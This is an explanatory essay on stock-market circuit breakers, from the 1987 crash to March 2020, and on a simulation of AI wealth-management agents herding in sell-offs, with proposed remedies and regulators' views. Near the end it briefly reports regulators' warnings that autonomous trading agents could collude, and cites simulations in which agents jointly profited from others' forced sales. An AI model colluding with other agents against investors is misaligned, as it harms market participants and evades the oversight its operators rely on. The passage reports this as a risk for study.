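The Brady Commission thought a halt would give firms time to settle up and check that everyone they dealt with was solvent, which had been in doubt during the clearing crisis of 20 October. It would also let investors who judge what shares are worth catch up with those who sell by formula, especially if the exchange published how far sell orders exceeded buy orders. The commission also argued that writing halts into the rules should dispel, in the years between crashes, the illusion of liquidity that had made portfolio insurance look safe. A pension fund that knows trading may stop after a large fall cannot count on selling everything on the way down.

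The commission acknowledged that halts trap investors in their positions and interfere with hedging, but argued that a violent market disrupts trading anyway. In October 1987, overloaded order systems, jammed telephone lines and unresponsive dealers had interrupted trading haphazardly. The commission preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

It also insisted that shares, futures and options stop together, because the breakdown of the DOT order system in New York had hurt the futures market and, through it, share prices. Moser (1990), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, pointed out that halting futures also has a drawback, since it breaks the normal link between futures prices and share prices.

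In *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (1991), Greenwald and Stein, who had both worked on the commission's staff, explain why buyers might need a pause. Investors have to place orders before they know everything that matters to the decision. A market order buys at whatever the price turns out to be. A limit order sets a maximum price, but it can't depend on why the price has fallen that far.

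An invented example shows how much this can discourage buying. An investor thinks a share is worth $100, give or take $10, and sees a price of $90. If the order is certain to go through at $90, the expected profit is $10 and its variance is 10², or 100. On a day like 19 October 1987, the order might go through well above or below $90. If this adds an independent uncertainty of $20, the variance rises to 10² + 20², or 500. In standard theory, an investor buys in proportion to the expected profit divided by the variance, so this investor now buys only a fifth as much, although the expected profit is still $10. A limit order would cap the price at $90, but it would also go through if bad news had just cut the share's value to $80.

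A well-designed halt can reduce both problems. The exchange can collect orders, announce the price at which buying and selling would balance, and let people change their orders before any trade takes place. Buyers then know roughly what they will pay and how much others want to sell. This argument gives little reason to expect a halt to help if nobody learns anything during it.

### How a threshold can attract prices

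The main objection is that people may hurry to sell before the halt begins, which economists call the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, shows that halts can make price movements larger by leading traders to trade earlier. Suppose 50 funds each want to sell $100 million of shares over the last two hours of the day. Spread evenly, their sales come to $2.5 billion an hour. If the market is down 6 per cent and will halt at 7, each fund may fear that it will be unable to finish, and try to sell everything at once. All $5 billion then reaches the market within minutes and triggers the halt. The threshold makes the funds sell at the same time, even if they have different reasons for selling.

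Subrahmanyam also found that even if a halt would close two linked markets together, some traders move from the main market to the smaller one. This lowers volatility and liquidity in the main market and raises both in the smaller one.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds that circuit breakers can make prices more volatile even if nobody is trying to finish a planned sale. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares normally rely on being able to sell some when prices drop. They cannot sell during a halt, so they have to sell some shares beforehand to reduce their debts. More cautious investors will buy these shares only at a lower price. Everyone can foresee this, so the price starts to fall as soon as a halt becomes likely.

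Suppose a halt would make shares 3 per cent cheaper than they would otherwise be. When the price is far from the threshold for a halt, a piece of bad news might lower it by about 1 per cent. Close to the threshold, the same news might also raise the chance of a halt from 20 to 70 per cent. That 50-point rise in the chance of a 3 per cent drop lowers the price by a further 1.5 per cent, which brings it closer to the threshold. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) conclude that a circuit breaker makes the market more likely to reach the threshold. In the published model, halts can leave investors better or worse off overall.

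A threshold might also discourage selling as prices approach it. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy points out that sellers who do not want to be stuck when trading stops may avoid placing the orders that would set off a halt. And if people are selling only because they fear that others will sell first, a halt may stop the rush. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares this kind of selling to a bank run and describes halts as the standard, though poorly understood, tool for containing it.

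The best statistics come from daily limits on the price movement of a single share or contract, because prices reach those limits far more often than market-wide thresholds. This evidence is also inconclusive. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reports that Hsieh and others found a magnet effect, in which prices are drawn towards their limits, in 439 Taiwanese shares in 2000, while Arak and Cook found that Treasury bond futures prices tended to turn back as they neared their limits. The Taiwanese share prices were drawn to upper limits as well as lower ones, so panic selling cannot fully explain the effect.

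### October 1987: halts without a plan

The markets had no common rules for halts on 20 October 1987. Besides the suspensions in Chicago, trading stopped in many individual shares in New York. The Dow rose while S&P 500 futures were shut and lost most of the gain after the futures reopened, so the halt seems to have postponed the fall rather than prevented it. But so much else changed during those hours that the halt's effect is impossible to isolate.

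Tel Aviv's exchange already had circuit breakers, and it disclosed the imbalance between buy and sell orders for an hour before each auction. In *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers*, Lauterbach and Ben-Zion (1993) found that the exchange's halts reduced both the order imbalance at the next day's opening and the initial fall in prices, but did not affect how far prices fell in the long run. This fits Greenwald and Stein's argument, since investors had both time and information, but the time did not make the shares worth more.

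### October 1997: the first planned halt in New York

The rules of 1988 stopped US trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400. Those were then falls of 12 and 19 per cent. By July 1996 share prices had risen so much that the same falls were only 4.5 and 7 per cent. The exchanges halved the halts that month, and later raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points.

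On Monday 27 October 1997, after steep falls in Asian markets, the Dow was down 350 points at 2.36 p.m. and trading stopped until 3.06 p.m. The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) notes that this was a fall of only 4.54 per cent, which the Dow had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. Within 24 minutes of trading resuming, the Dow reached the second threshold, which closed the market half an hour early. The table gives the average speed at which S&P 500 shares fell and the "effective spread", a measure of trading costs equal to twice the gap between a trade's price and the midpoint of the buying and selling quotes.

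| Time | Fall per minute (per cent) | Effective spread (cents a share) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.30 a.m. to 1.03 p.m. | 0.01 | 10.6 |
| 1.03 to 2.35 p.m. | 0.03 | 12.9 |
| 3.06 to 3.30 p.m. | 0.10 | 18.1 |

Prices fell more than three times as fast after the first halt as in the hour and a half before it. Nearly all the firms that SEC staff interviewed thought the second threshold had acted as a magnet. But the fall did not steadily speed up as prices neared that threshold, and shares might have fallen faster that afternoon anyway. The evidence for a magnet effect before the first halt is weaker. The Dow came within seven points of the first threshold at 1.59 p.m. and then recovered about 70 points, and trading volume did not surge before the halt.

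Goldstein and Kavajecz (2000), in *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*, compared orders for 100 stocks in three half hours: one when the Dow was far from the threshold, one during that near miss, and one that ended in the halt. Bursts of large sell orders appeared in all three, so a falling market alone could explain them. Unusually large cancellations of buy orders were concentrated in the last nine minutes of the two half hours that ended close to the threshold. If there was a magnet effect, it seems to have come at least partly from buyers withdrawing.

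The halt did not bring buyers back. During it, the average number of shares investors had offered to buy through limit orders fell from 109,138 to 107,163 per stock, and the number of stocks with no such orders rose from four of the 100 to 15. The exchange was still accepting orders, but some traders may not have known that. The gap between the best limit orders to buy and to sell widened from $0.75 on Monday to $2.90 on Tuesday, but specialists and brokers on the exchange floor kept the quoted gap at about $0.25. The Dow fell another 2.6 per cent on Tuesday morning, then ended the day 4.7 per cent up.

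The SEC's staff called the first halt "benign" but of little use. Few firms had payments or systems to sort out, and most shares had no large imbalance of orders for the exchange to announce. By Greenwald and Stein's reasoning, the halt could do little good because buyers faced little uncertainty. The day was therefore a poor test of what halts do in a severe crash.

Traders also responded differently to the approaching halt. Some firms that were hedging options moved their sales from shares to futures, which they could trade faster before the halt. Firms that used statistical models to trade shares told the SEC's staff that the approaching thresholds had not changed the size or frequency of their sales, because their models did not include halts. The magnet effect depends on traders anticipating the halt, so it might be stronger among AI agents that can reason about market rules than among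 simple programs.

In April 1998 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the Dow and began recalculating the equivalent number of points every quarter. They also made it much less likely that a fall late in the day would close the market early. The early close in 1997 had cost one firm more than $1 million because it could not close out an options position, and the losses could have been much worse on a day when many options expired.

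### Single shares in 2015 and the whole Chinese market in 2016

After the flash crash of May 2010, US exchanges introduced short pauses in trading for any share whose price moved too quickly. These pauses, and delays in opening shares, can disrupt the pricing of exchange-traded funds, which own baskets of shares and are themselves traded on an exchange. Arbitrageurs keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, as they do with index futures, but they can't do this safely if parts of the basket are not trading.

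On 24 August 2015, safeguards against a collapse in prices delayed the start of New York trading in nearly half the shares that exchange-traded funds owned. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 19 per cent of the funds fell by 20 per cent or more that day. Late openings had also misled arbitrageurs on 19 October 1987. Both episodes support the commission's view that linked markets should stop and restart together.

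China tried market-wide halts at the start of January 2016. A 5 per cent fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. Prices reached both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, each time hitting the second within minutes of reopening. According to an MIT Sloan article, the authorities soon abolished the system, which Hui Chen, who co-wrote *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, called "clearly not a successful experiment". Wang, Kim and colleagues also judge it unfavourably in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*.

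The thresholds may have caused much of the trouble because they were so close together. When trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to do it immediately. But two days are too few to separate the effect of the thresholds from the effect of whatever started the falls.

### The present US rules and March 2020

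The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021) sets out the US rules, which the exchanges adopted as a pilot scheme in 2012 and proposed in 2021 to make permanent. They measure the fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3.25 p.m. | From 3.25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13 per cent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
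| 20 per cent | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each of the first two thresholds can halt trading only once a day. The S&P 500 lost 20.5 per cent on 19 October 1987, so if prices followed the same path today, trading would halt twice for 15 minutes and then end for the day only minutes early.

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell to the 7 per cent circuit-breaker threshold on four days, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

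| Day | Start of the halt | Change in the S&P 500 at the close (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 March | 9.34 a.m. | −7.6 |
| Thursday 12 March | 9.35 a.m. | −9.5 |
| Monday 16 March | 9.30 a.m. | −12.0 |
| Wednesday 18 March | 12.56 p.m. | −5.2 |

The markets stopped in a far more orderly way than in 1987. Staff from the exchanges, regulators and clearinghouses were already on a shared telephone line when each halt began. More than 9,000 shares and about 900,000 options series stopped trading. The futures exchange had to halt its contracts manually and did so about a minute later, after some 4,400 contracts had traded.

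The working group found that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. The group consisted of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so its members were partly judging their own system. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study by the exchanges' international trade body, also found that returns steadied and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found mixed effects. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling quotes increased immediately after the reopenings, but investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

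The summary of the World Federation of Exchanges' study reports that trading costs fell after the halts, but Investment Executive quotes the federation as saying that dealers widened their quotes because they were more uncertain. These findings are hard to reconcile, though they could both be true if quotes were wide at the reopening and narrowed later. The federation's *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* adds that dealers were more reluctant to trade after market-wide halts than after halts in single shares.

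Researchers also disagree about whether the threshold acted as a magnet. The trade body found that traders held back just before the halts, whereas Chen and colleagues report evidence for the rise in volatility and trading that their model predicts. March 2020 provides little evidence because the market approached the threshold gradually during normal hours on only one day, 18 March, when it took about two hours. On 9 and 12 March the index reached the threshold in less than six minutes, and on 16 March it crossed it one second after the opening, before most of its shares had traded.

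Before the first three halts, S&P 500 futures had fallen 5 per cent overnight, the most their exchange allowed. Traders therefore had no futures price to show how much lower shares might open. The futures exchange has since widened the overnight limit to 7 per cent. When shares are halted for 15 minutes, it now reopens futures five minutes before shares, so that investors have a price to guide their orders. This early reopening is a practical version of what Greenwald and Stein recommend.

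### Did the halts make any of these falls smaller?

It is hard to tell whether a halt stops a crash because nobody can observe the same day without it. On 9 March 2020, trading halted when the S&P 500 was down about 7 per cent, and the index closed down 7.6 per cent. It might have closed there anyway, or the halt might have prevented a fall of 12 per cent. Comparing prices before and after a halt is misleading because exchanges stop trading only at unusually bad moments, and an extremely volatile quarter of an hour is likely to be followed by a calmer one even if nobody intervenes. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve was also cutting interest rates and offering emergency loans, which could have steadied prices.

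Researchers often get round such problems by comparing people or firms affected by a measure with those that are not. A market-wide halt stops every US share at once, so researchers have to compare it with other days or other countries. Dozens of markets fell in October 1987, and comparing them gives little sign that circuit breakers helped. Fortune reports that Roll found no significant relationship between price limits and the size of a country's crash. *Critical Market Crashes* points out that France, Switzerland and Israel, which had strict circuit breakers, suffered some of the largest total losses. These comparisons do not show that halts make crashes worse, because countries with volatile markets may be more likely to adopt strict limits.

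Fortune also looked at routine market closures. Between 1980 and 1992, the S&P 500's daily trading range was about 18 per cent wider after three-day breaks than on other days, while ordinary weekends made no clear difference. But more news builds up over a long weekend than in a 15-minute halt, and he warns against applying the result to emergency halts.

The evidence is more favourable to the commission's modest aims. In March 2020, linked markets stopped and restarted on a timetable, without the confusion of 1987. Halts can also give buyers time to respond, as they seem to have done in Tel Aviv and on some days in March 2020, though not in 1997. The argument that halts protect the payment system is based mainly on what went wrong in 1987. A 15-minute halt is long enough to check positions and telephone a bank, but some payments on 20 October 1987 were hours late. None of these studies gives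 good evidence that halts reduce the total fall in prices.

### Sales that wait for the reopening

If trading resumes at the same price after a 15-minute halt, a hedging rule requires almost exactly the same sales as before. In the earlier one-year example with a $100 floor, the insurer holds 54 shares for every 100 insured when the price is $100. The market then drops to $93 and halts before the insurer can trade.

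| Price at the reopening ($) | Shares the rule allows, per 100 insured | Shares still to sell |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 48 | 6 |
| 93 | 40 | 14 |
| 90 | 33 | 21 |

The halt reduces the insurer's sales only if others buy enough to raise the price. The feedback gain depends on the amount insured, the steepness of the rule and price impact, and a halt can change only price impact. If the gain is 0.5, news that would lower the price by 5 per cent on its own leads to a total fall of 10 per cent. If the halt attracts enough buyers to lower the gain to 0.3, the total fall is about 7 per cent. If it scares buyers away and the gain rises to 0.7, the total fall is almost 17 per cent.

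Halts also make the rule less reliable, because they can turn a gradual fall into a jump. Insurers who expect a halt may sell more than their rule requires beforehand, so their selling increases more sharply as the market nears the threshold. In the longer run, they may insure less or buy real puts, as the commission hoped. The halts of 1997 are no test of this, because the SEC's staff found relatively few sales of shares for dynamic hedging that day.

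The weekend before the 1987 crash was in effect a trading halt of more than 65 hours. Investors had plenty of time to look for bargains, but nobody told them how much the portfolio insurers still had to sell. On Monday the insurers sold more than on any other day of the crash.

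## What would keep AI agents from all selling at once?

A halt stops trading temporarily but leaves in place the rules that make investors sell. Three other remedies would act earlier. If investors used AI models from different companies, a mistake by one model would affect fewer of them. If agents followed different selling rules, fewer would sell on the same day after the same fall in prices. If the companies that operate agents disclosed planned sales, buyers could get money ready and would know that the sales were not a sign of bad news.

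In the feedback formula, varied rules make selling less steep, while disclosure and halts can reduce price impact. Varied models can make the first fall smaller if it starts with a mistake, but they do neither of these things. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tests most of these remedies, but not disclosure, in a simulation of wealth management by AI agents.

### How the simulated agents invest

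Each client in the simulation has an agent that divides the client's money between cash and 20 large US shares. When the client and agent talk, the agent forms a view of which shares will do well and adjusts the portfolio. Clients are more likely to talk to their agents after large price movements. The chance is 10 per cent after a day with no change in the market and 70 per cent after a movement four times the usual size.

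Every agent also checks its client's risk every day, even without a conversation. Three in ten agents halve a client's risky holdings once the portfolio has fallen 15 per cent from its peak. Half of the agents have a volatility target, so they hold less when prices have recently moved a lot. They all estimate volatility the same way, giving the latest day's squared price change a weight of 6 per cent and the previous estimate 94 per cent.

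Suppose prices usually move by 1 per cent a day, a volatility of about 16 per cent a year, and then fall 5 per cent in one day. The new daily volatility estimate is √(0.94 × 1² + 0.06 × 5²), or 1.56 per cent, which is about 25 per cent a year. The rule starts to cut holdings when volatility passes roughly 20 per cent, so the agent keeps 20/25 of its shares and sells a fifth. By Leland's rule of thumb, a portfolio insurer would sell about a tenth. If the same 5 per cent fall took a month, the insurer would still sell a tenth, but the agent would sell nothing because no single day was unusual. An agent with a volatility target also sells after a sudden rise.

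Despite these differences, Kohli's experiment is a closer counterpart to portfolio insurance than the other experiments with AI traders. The agents that Ross and colleagues tested sold because they relied on misleading commentary, and Goldstein's sold to exploit trend followers. Kohli's agents sell because prices have moved, to protect a client from further losses, regardless of their estimates of what shares are worth. They manage 5 per cent of the market in Kohli's standard case, while portfolio insurers covered about 3 or 4 per cent in 1987.

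Prices respond to the agents' trades by a square-root rule:

fall in price = daily volatility × √(agents' outstanding net sales ÷ a normal day's volume).

With daily volatility of 1.2 per cent, net sales of a quarter of a day's volume lower the price by 0.6 per cent, and a full day's volume lowers it by 1.2 per cent. The effect wears off as the market absorbs about 5 per cent of the outstanding sales each day. All other price movements come from the 20 companies' real returns between 1990 and 2022, which Kohli cut into blocks averaging 20 days and joined in random order.

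### Millions of clients, about two opinions

Kohli calibrates the similarity of the agents' views to real data. In September 2026 one company accounted for 80.5 per cent of the world's chatbot use, so two random users had about a 66 per cent chance of using the same company's chatbot. Kohli assumes that 60 per cent of the variation in an agent's views comes from its AI model and the rest from the client's circumstances. The correlation between two agents' views is then 0.6 if they use the same provider. If they use different providers it is 0.29, because Ross and colleagues found that about half of the variation in one model's trading is common to other models.

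The average correlation is 0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 0.29, or about 0.49. Any large number of such clients therefore counts as about two independent ones under the formula for the effective number of decision-makers. Ten equally popular providers would raise that number only to about three.

When Kohli varied the AI providers' market shares, extreme selling did not increase with concentration, so adding providers may not reduce it. Kohli measured extreme selling as the five-day price fall, caused by the agents' own trades, that was exceeded in only 1 per cent of five-day periods. In the standard case, this fall was between about 1.4 and 2 per cent, depending on the set of random runs.

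The agents' opinions mattered little because they were mostly about which shares to prefer. An agent that rates one company poorly sells its shares and buys another's, which can push both prices far from their true value but hardly moves the market as a whole. The risk rules, by contrast, make agents sell all their shares together. Kohli also gave the same opinions to an old-fashioned automated adviser, which reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates. Extreme selling was 1.5 to 1.9 times as high with the AI agents, because they checked every client daily and traded at once.

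Extreme selling also increased with the agents' share of the market, but doubling that share raised it by only about 39 per cent. This risk would have been hard to see in ordinary statistics, since the market's annual volatility was 19.5 per cent without agents and 19.7 per cent when they held 15 per cent of the market.

### Different models or different rules?

Kohli tested each remedy on the same price histories and clients as the standard case, so the differences come from the remedy. The table gives the change in extreme selling and in clients' annual return after allowing for risk and trading costs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

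| Remedy | Change in extreme selling (per cent) | Change in clients' return (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | 0 ± 5 | 0.0 ± 0.2 |
| Views that depend more on the client | +6 ± 3 | +0.4 ± 0.1 |
| Random noise added to each agent's views | +3 ± 4 | −0.9 ± 0.2 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24 ± 6 | +0.4 ± 0.1 |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | −52 ± 6 | 0.0 ± 0.3 |
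| Participation limit | −35 ± 4 | 0.0 ± 0.2 |
| The last three remedies together | −63 ± 4 | +0.4 ± 0.3 |

With varied settings, agents have different volatility targets, loss limits and ways of weighting past prices. The participation limit applies only to AI agents. Once their combined trading reaches 20 per cent of a day's volume, the limit allows them no more than 10 per cent.

Together, the three successful remedies cut extreme selling by 63 per cent. Because they overlap, this is less than the 76 per cent expected if each removed its usual percentage of whatever selling the others left. Varied settings alone achieve most of the actual reduction. They also make the participation limit restrict trading less often. It did so on 15 per cent of days by itself, but on fewer than 1 per cent when Kohli combined it with the other two remedies.

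The best remedy depends on the rule the agents follow. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings reduced extreme selling by 65 per cent, and spreading trades over five days reduced it by 19 per cent. When every agent sold after losses instead, spreading trades reduced it by 34 per cent. Varying the settings had no clear effect in that case, because clients with different mixes of shares and cash already reached a 15 per cent loss at different times.

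Frey and Stremme's model of portfolio insurance independently supports varying the loss limits at which agents sell. A single fund has little reason to choose an unusual limit for the sake of the market, but a platform with a million clients can vary the limits among them. It would then have to explain why it sold one client's shares after a 12 per cent loss and an identical client's after 18 per cent.

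Kohli's simulation also includes the US rule that stops trading after a 7 per cent fall. Agents whose trades lower prices by about 2 per cent in a bad week rarely trigger it alone. A market-wide halt therefore does little about this selling until something else has caused a steep fall. Even then, the evidence from real halts does not show that they reduce the total fall.

### Past crashes with AI agents added

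To see what the agents might do in a real crash, Kohli replayed share prices from several episodes and added agents managing 10 per cent of the market. The table shows how much the agents changed the largest fall in an index of the 20 shares.

| Episode | Fall without agents (per cent) | Change with agents (percentage points) | Change with agents and all three remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, collapse of Long-Term Capital Management | 25.3 | +2.5 | +0.7 |
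| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8 | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| 2020, Covid-19 | 39.7 | +8.6 | +2.5 |

In 2020 the agents deepened the fall by 8.58 percentage points, from about 40 per cent to 48. The remedies reduced the extra fall to 2.52 points, but the margin of error was 2.63 points, so the three runs do not show precisely how well the remedies worked.

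The agents did the most harm in 2020 because prices fell quickly. In 2008 the market took many months to reach its lowest point. The agents sold early, at times lowering prices by as much as 6 per cent, then bought again when volatility fell, before the final low. The 1987 crash took four days, so by this reasoning it is more like 2020 than 2008.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

These results come from one simulation by one author. Kohli has published the code, so others can check the calculations, but there are no public data on how AI wealth managers trade or what risk limits they use. Kohli tried 14 variations, such as stronger price impact or more agents, and the three remedies reduced extreme selling by 59 to 70 per cent in all of them. The choice of numbers is therefore less of a concern than the model's structure, which has three features that could change the conclusions.

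Kohli's result about AI providers comes partly from the assumptions. Every agent uses the same volatility estimate, and its risk limits don't depend on which company made its model, so changing the mix of providers cannot make the selling rules more varied. But real clients might ask a chatbot what loss limit to set. If the most popular model usually suggested 15 per cent, most clients would have the same rule, and more competition among providers could then reduce extreme selling.

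The square-root rule for price impact may understate how far selling lowers prices. The portfolio insurers of 1987 sold about 67 per cent of a normal day's volume. Under Kohli's formula, that would have lowered prices by about 1 per cent at the volatility that prevailed before the crash, and by about 4 per cent at the volatility the agents would have estimated after Monday's fall. Kyle and Obizhaeva's main estimates are 12 to 17 per cent. Kohli also tried making the fall proportional to sales, but still assumed that selling a full day's volume would lower prices by only about 1.2 per cent. On Kyle and Obizhaeva's figures, it would lower them by about 27 per cent. If their account of 1987 is right, AI agents would probably do much more damage than Kohli reports.

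Other investors appear in the simulation only through the price formula, so none of them can buy bargains or sell ahead of the agents. Bargain hunters would make the price falls smaller. Traders who sell ahead could make them larger, particularly when agents spread their sales over several days or reach the participation limit, because both leave a backlog of sales that others can predict. The Brady Commission thought traders sold ahead for this reason in October 1987.

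Another test suggests how a much worse crash could happen. Kohli let buyers withdraw as volatility rose, which resembles Brunnermeier and Pedersen's account of dealers who can buy less as prices fall. The simulation stayed stable when the agents' sales could move prices up to twice as far as usual. When they could move prices up to three times as far, prices in one of three runs moved away from their true value without bound. With the remedies in place, all three runs stayed stable. This test may matter more than the average results, although it rests on very few runs.

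The replays also assume that agents manage 10 per cent of the market. The largest digital adviser that Kohli cites advises on $344.6 billion, well under 1 per cent of the value of US shares. In a survey from March 2026, 62 per cent of 938 US investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions, but asking a chatbot for advice is very different from letting it sell automatically. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), professional traders said they expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. Some clients might also move to AI agents from funds that already sell when volatility rises. Those funds' sales already affected prices in 2020, so the replay may count some selling twice.

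### When the choice of model does matter

The finding that varied models do not help seems to conflict with the misinformation experiment by Ross and colleagues because the agents were wrong about different things. In that experiment, a shared false belief made AI agents trade in the wrong direction, and their market had only one share, so a mistake about it was a mistake about the whole market. Kohli's agents usually disagree about which of 20 shares is best, and most of those mistakes cancel out in the index.

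Kohli also tested mistakes about the market as a whole, by making agents too pessimistic for five days. The number of providers then mattered a great deal if the error affected only one of them:

| Who receives the false information | Largest fall caused (per cent) |
|---|---|
| One provider with 80 per cent of clients | 1.05 |
| One provider with 40 per cent of clients | 0.67 |
| One of ten equal providers | 0.19 |
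| All providers, at present market shares | 1.22 |
| All providers, if there were ten equal ones | 1.28 |

Having more providers therefore protects the market against a fault or an attack that affects one company's model, but not against a false report that every model reads and believes. The three remedies for selling rules reduce the fall after such a report from 1.22 to 0.64 per cent, because fewer agents respond to the first drop by selling more.

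### What could operators disclose?

Buyers would not learn from any of these remedies why agents are selling. According to the theory of hidden hedging, whether buyers know the reason could matter more than the amount sold. Admati and Pfleiderer (1991) analysed advance announcements of trades, like Kidder Peabody's for Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*. In their model, investors who trade for reasons unrelated to a share's value usually pay less to trade if they announce their orders beforehand. The effect on other investors is ambiguous, partly because an unannounced order then looks more likely to come from someone with private information.

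This kind of announcement suits sales triggered by a loss limit, because others can check both the rule and the prices that triggered it. An agent that also sells based on an AI model's opinion would have to separate out those orders, which don't suit this kind of announcement because they might reflect bad news.

If agents announce their sales in advance, other traders may sell first. Suppose agents are going to sell enough over the next five days to lower a share's price from $100 to $97. If only one trader knows this, that trader can sell at $100 today and buy back at $97. If all investors know it, and know that the company is still worth $100, many will want to buy at $99, and the early seller will make little or nothing. So an announcement is safest when everyone receives it at the same time and early enough for buyers to raise money.

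A rule that keeps selling as prices fall needs something closer to the display of anonymous orders that Grossman proposed. The operators of AI agents could publish one combined figure for how much their agents would sell at each size of market fall, for example $4 billion of shares if the market fell 5 per cent and $10 billion if it fell 10 per cent. They can work out these figures by running their agents on simulated price falls. For agents based on language models, the figures would be estimates, because small changes in wording can change what the agents do.

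The figures should not reveal individual clients' limits, or how much of a large order remains to be sold. Even a combined figure can be dangerous if many agents have the same limit. Suppose it showed that agents would sell $20 billion once the market was 15 per cent below its peak. If the market was already down 14 per cent, traders could profit by selling enough to trigger those sales. If the same $20 billion were spread evenly over ten different limits, reaching each one would trigger only $2 billion of sales. Disclosure is therefore safer when operators have already varied their rules.

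Kohli describes a way to add up trades without exposing clients. Each platform totals its own clients' trades, and software combines the encrypted totals so that regulators see only the sum for the whole market, with a little random noise added. Kohli designed this for regulators and past trades, but the same method could work for planned sales that operators publish. In the simulation with ten million clients, a participation limit based on the noisy total worked as well as one based on exact figures. It worked less well with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, when the noise triggered it on an extra 23 per cent of days. The noise hides clients but not companies, so if one platform dominated the market, the total would come close to revealing that platform's plans.

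Regulators would learn more from such totals than from counting AI providers. Kohli generated 240 markets with randomly chosen features and tried to use data from the first half of each to predict extreme selling in the second half. An index based on the agents' combined trades, market volatility and price impact explained 56 per cent of the differences between markets. The agents' share of the market explained 23 per cent, and the concentration of providers explained none.

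### What regulators have proposed

The Bank of England has discussed the problem in most detail. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets, but he named herding as a possible one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026 the Bank was planning to test for herding of a kind that could make sell-offs worse (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026).

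Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden went further in a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She warned that agents which respond alike to the same triggers could increase volatility in a crisis, although trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank was working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on Project Logos. The project runs simulations in which AI agents act as portfolio managers, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

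Breeden suggested that developers could build public policy goals into what agents try to achieve, and that regulators could create "circuit breakers or kill switches" to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Agents with public policy goals would face a conflict whenever a client wanted to sell but waiting would be better for the market. Circuit breakers or kill switches could remove buyers as well as sellers, as New York's restriction on index arbitrage did in the futures market on 20 October 1987. A limit only on agents' net sales, like one side of Kohli's participation limit, would avoid that problem.

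Breeden also said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person could not realistically approve every action. Seers (2026) of Reuters described this as a potential shift, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Breeden did not propose a specific rule in the speech. Since 2018, the European Union's technical standards for algorithmic trading have required each firm to be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, but each firm can cancel only its own orders this way.

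In November Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). These risks call for different remedies, because varied risk limits would do little against agents that had learned to profit together from other investors' forced sales, as agents did in Goldstein's simulations. The same month Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the related problem of traders who use a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

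International guidance has concentrated on individual firms. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, held a consultation in June and in October published 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). The practices cover areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). But a firm can supervise and test its agents carefully and still give them the same loss limit as its competitors.

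The Financial Policy Committee acknowledged this gap in its November assessment, which Business Quarter summarises. It warned that agents could together put markets under pressure even if each one worked as intended, but it considered their use in the most important financial functions still limited. In a survey that the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 46 per cent of the firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered all kinds of financial work, so these percentages do not show how many of the agents can sell shares.

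## Does the comparison hold for AI agents outside financial markets?

AI agents also charge cars, write software and sort job applications. They can act alike in these jobs too, but similarity alone does not cause a crash.

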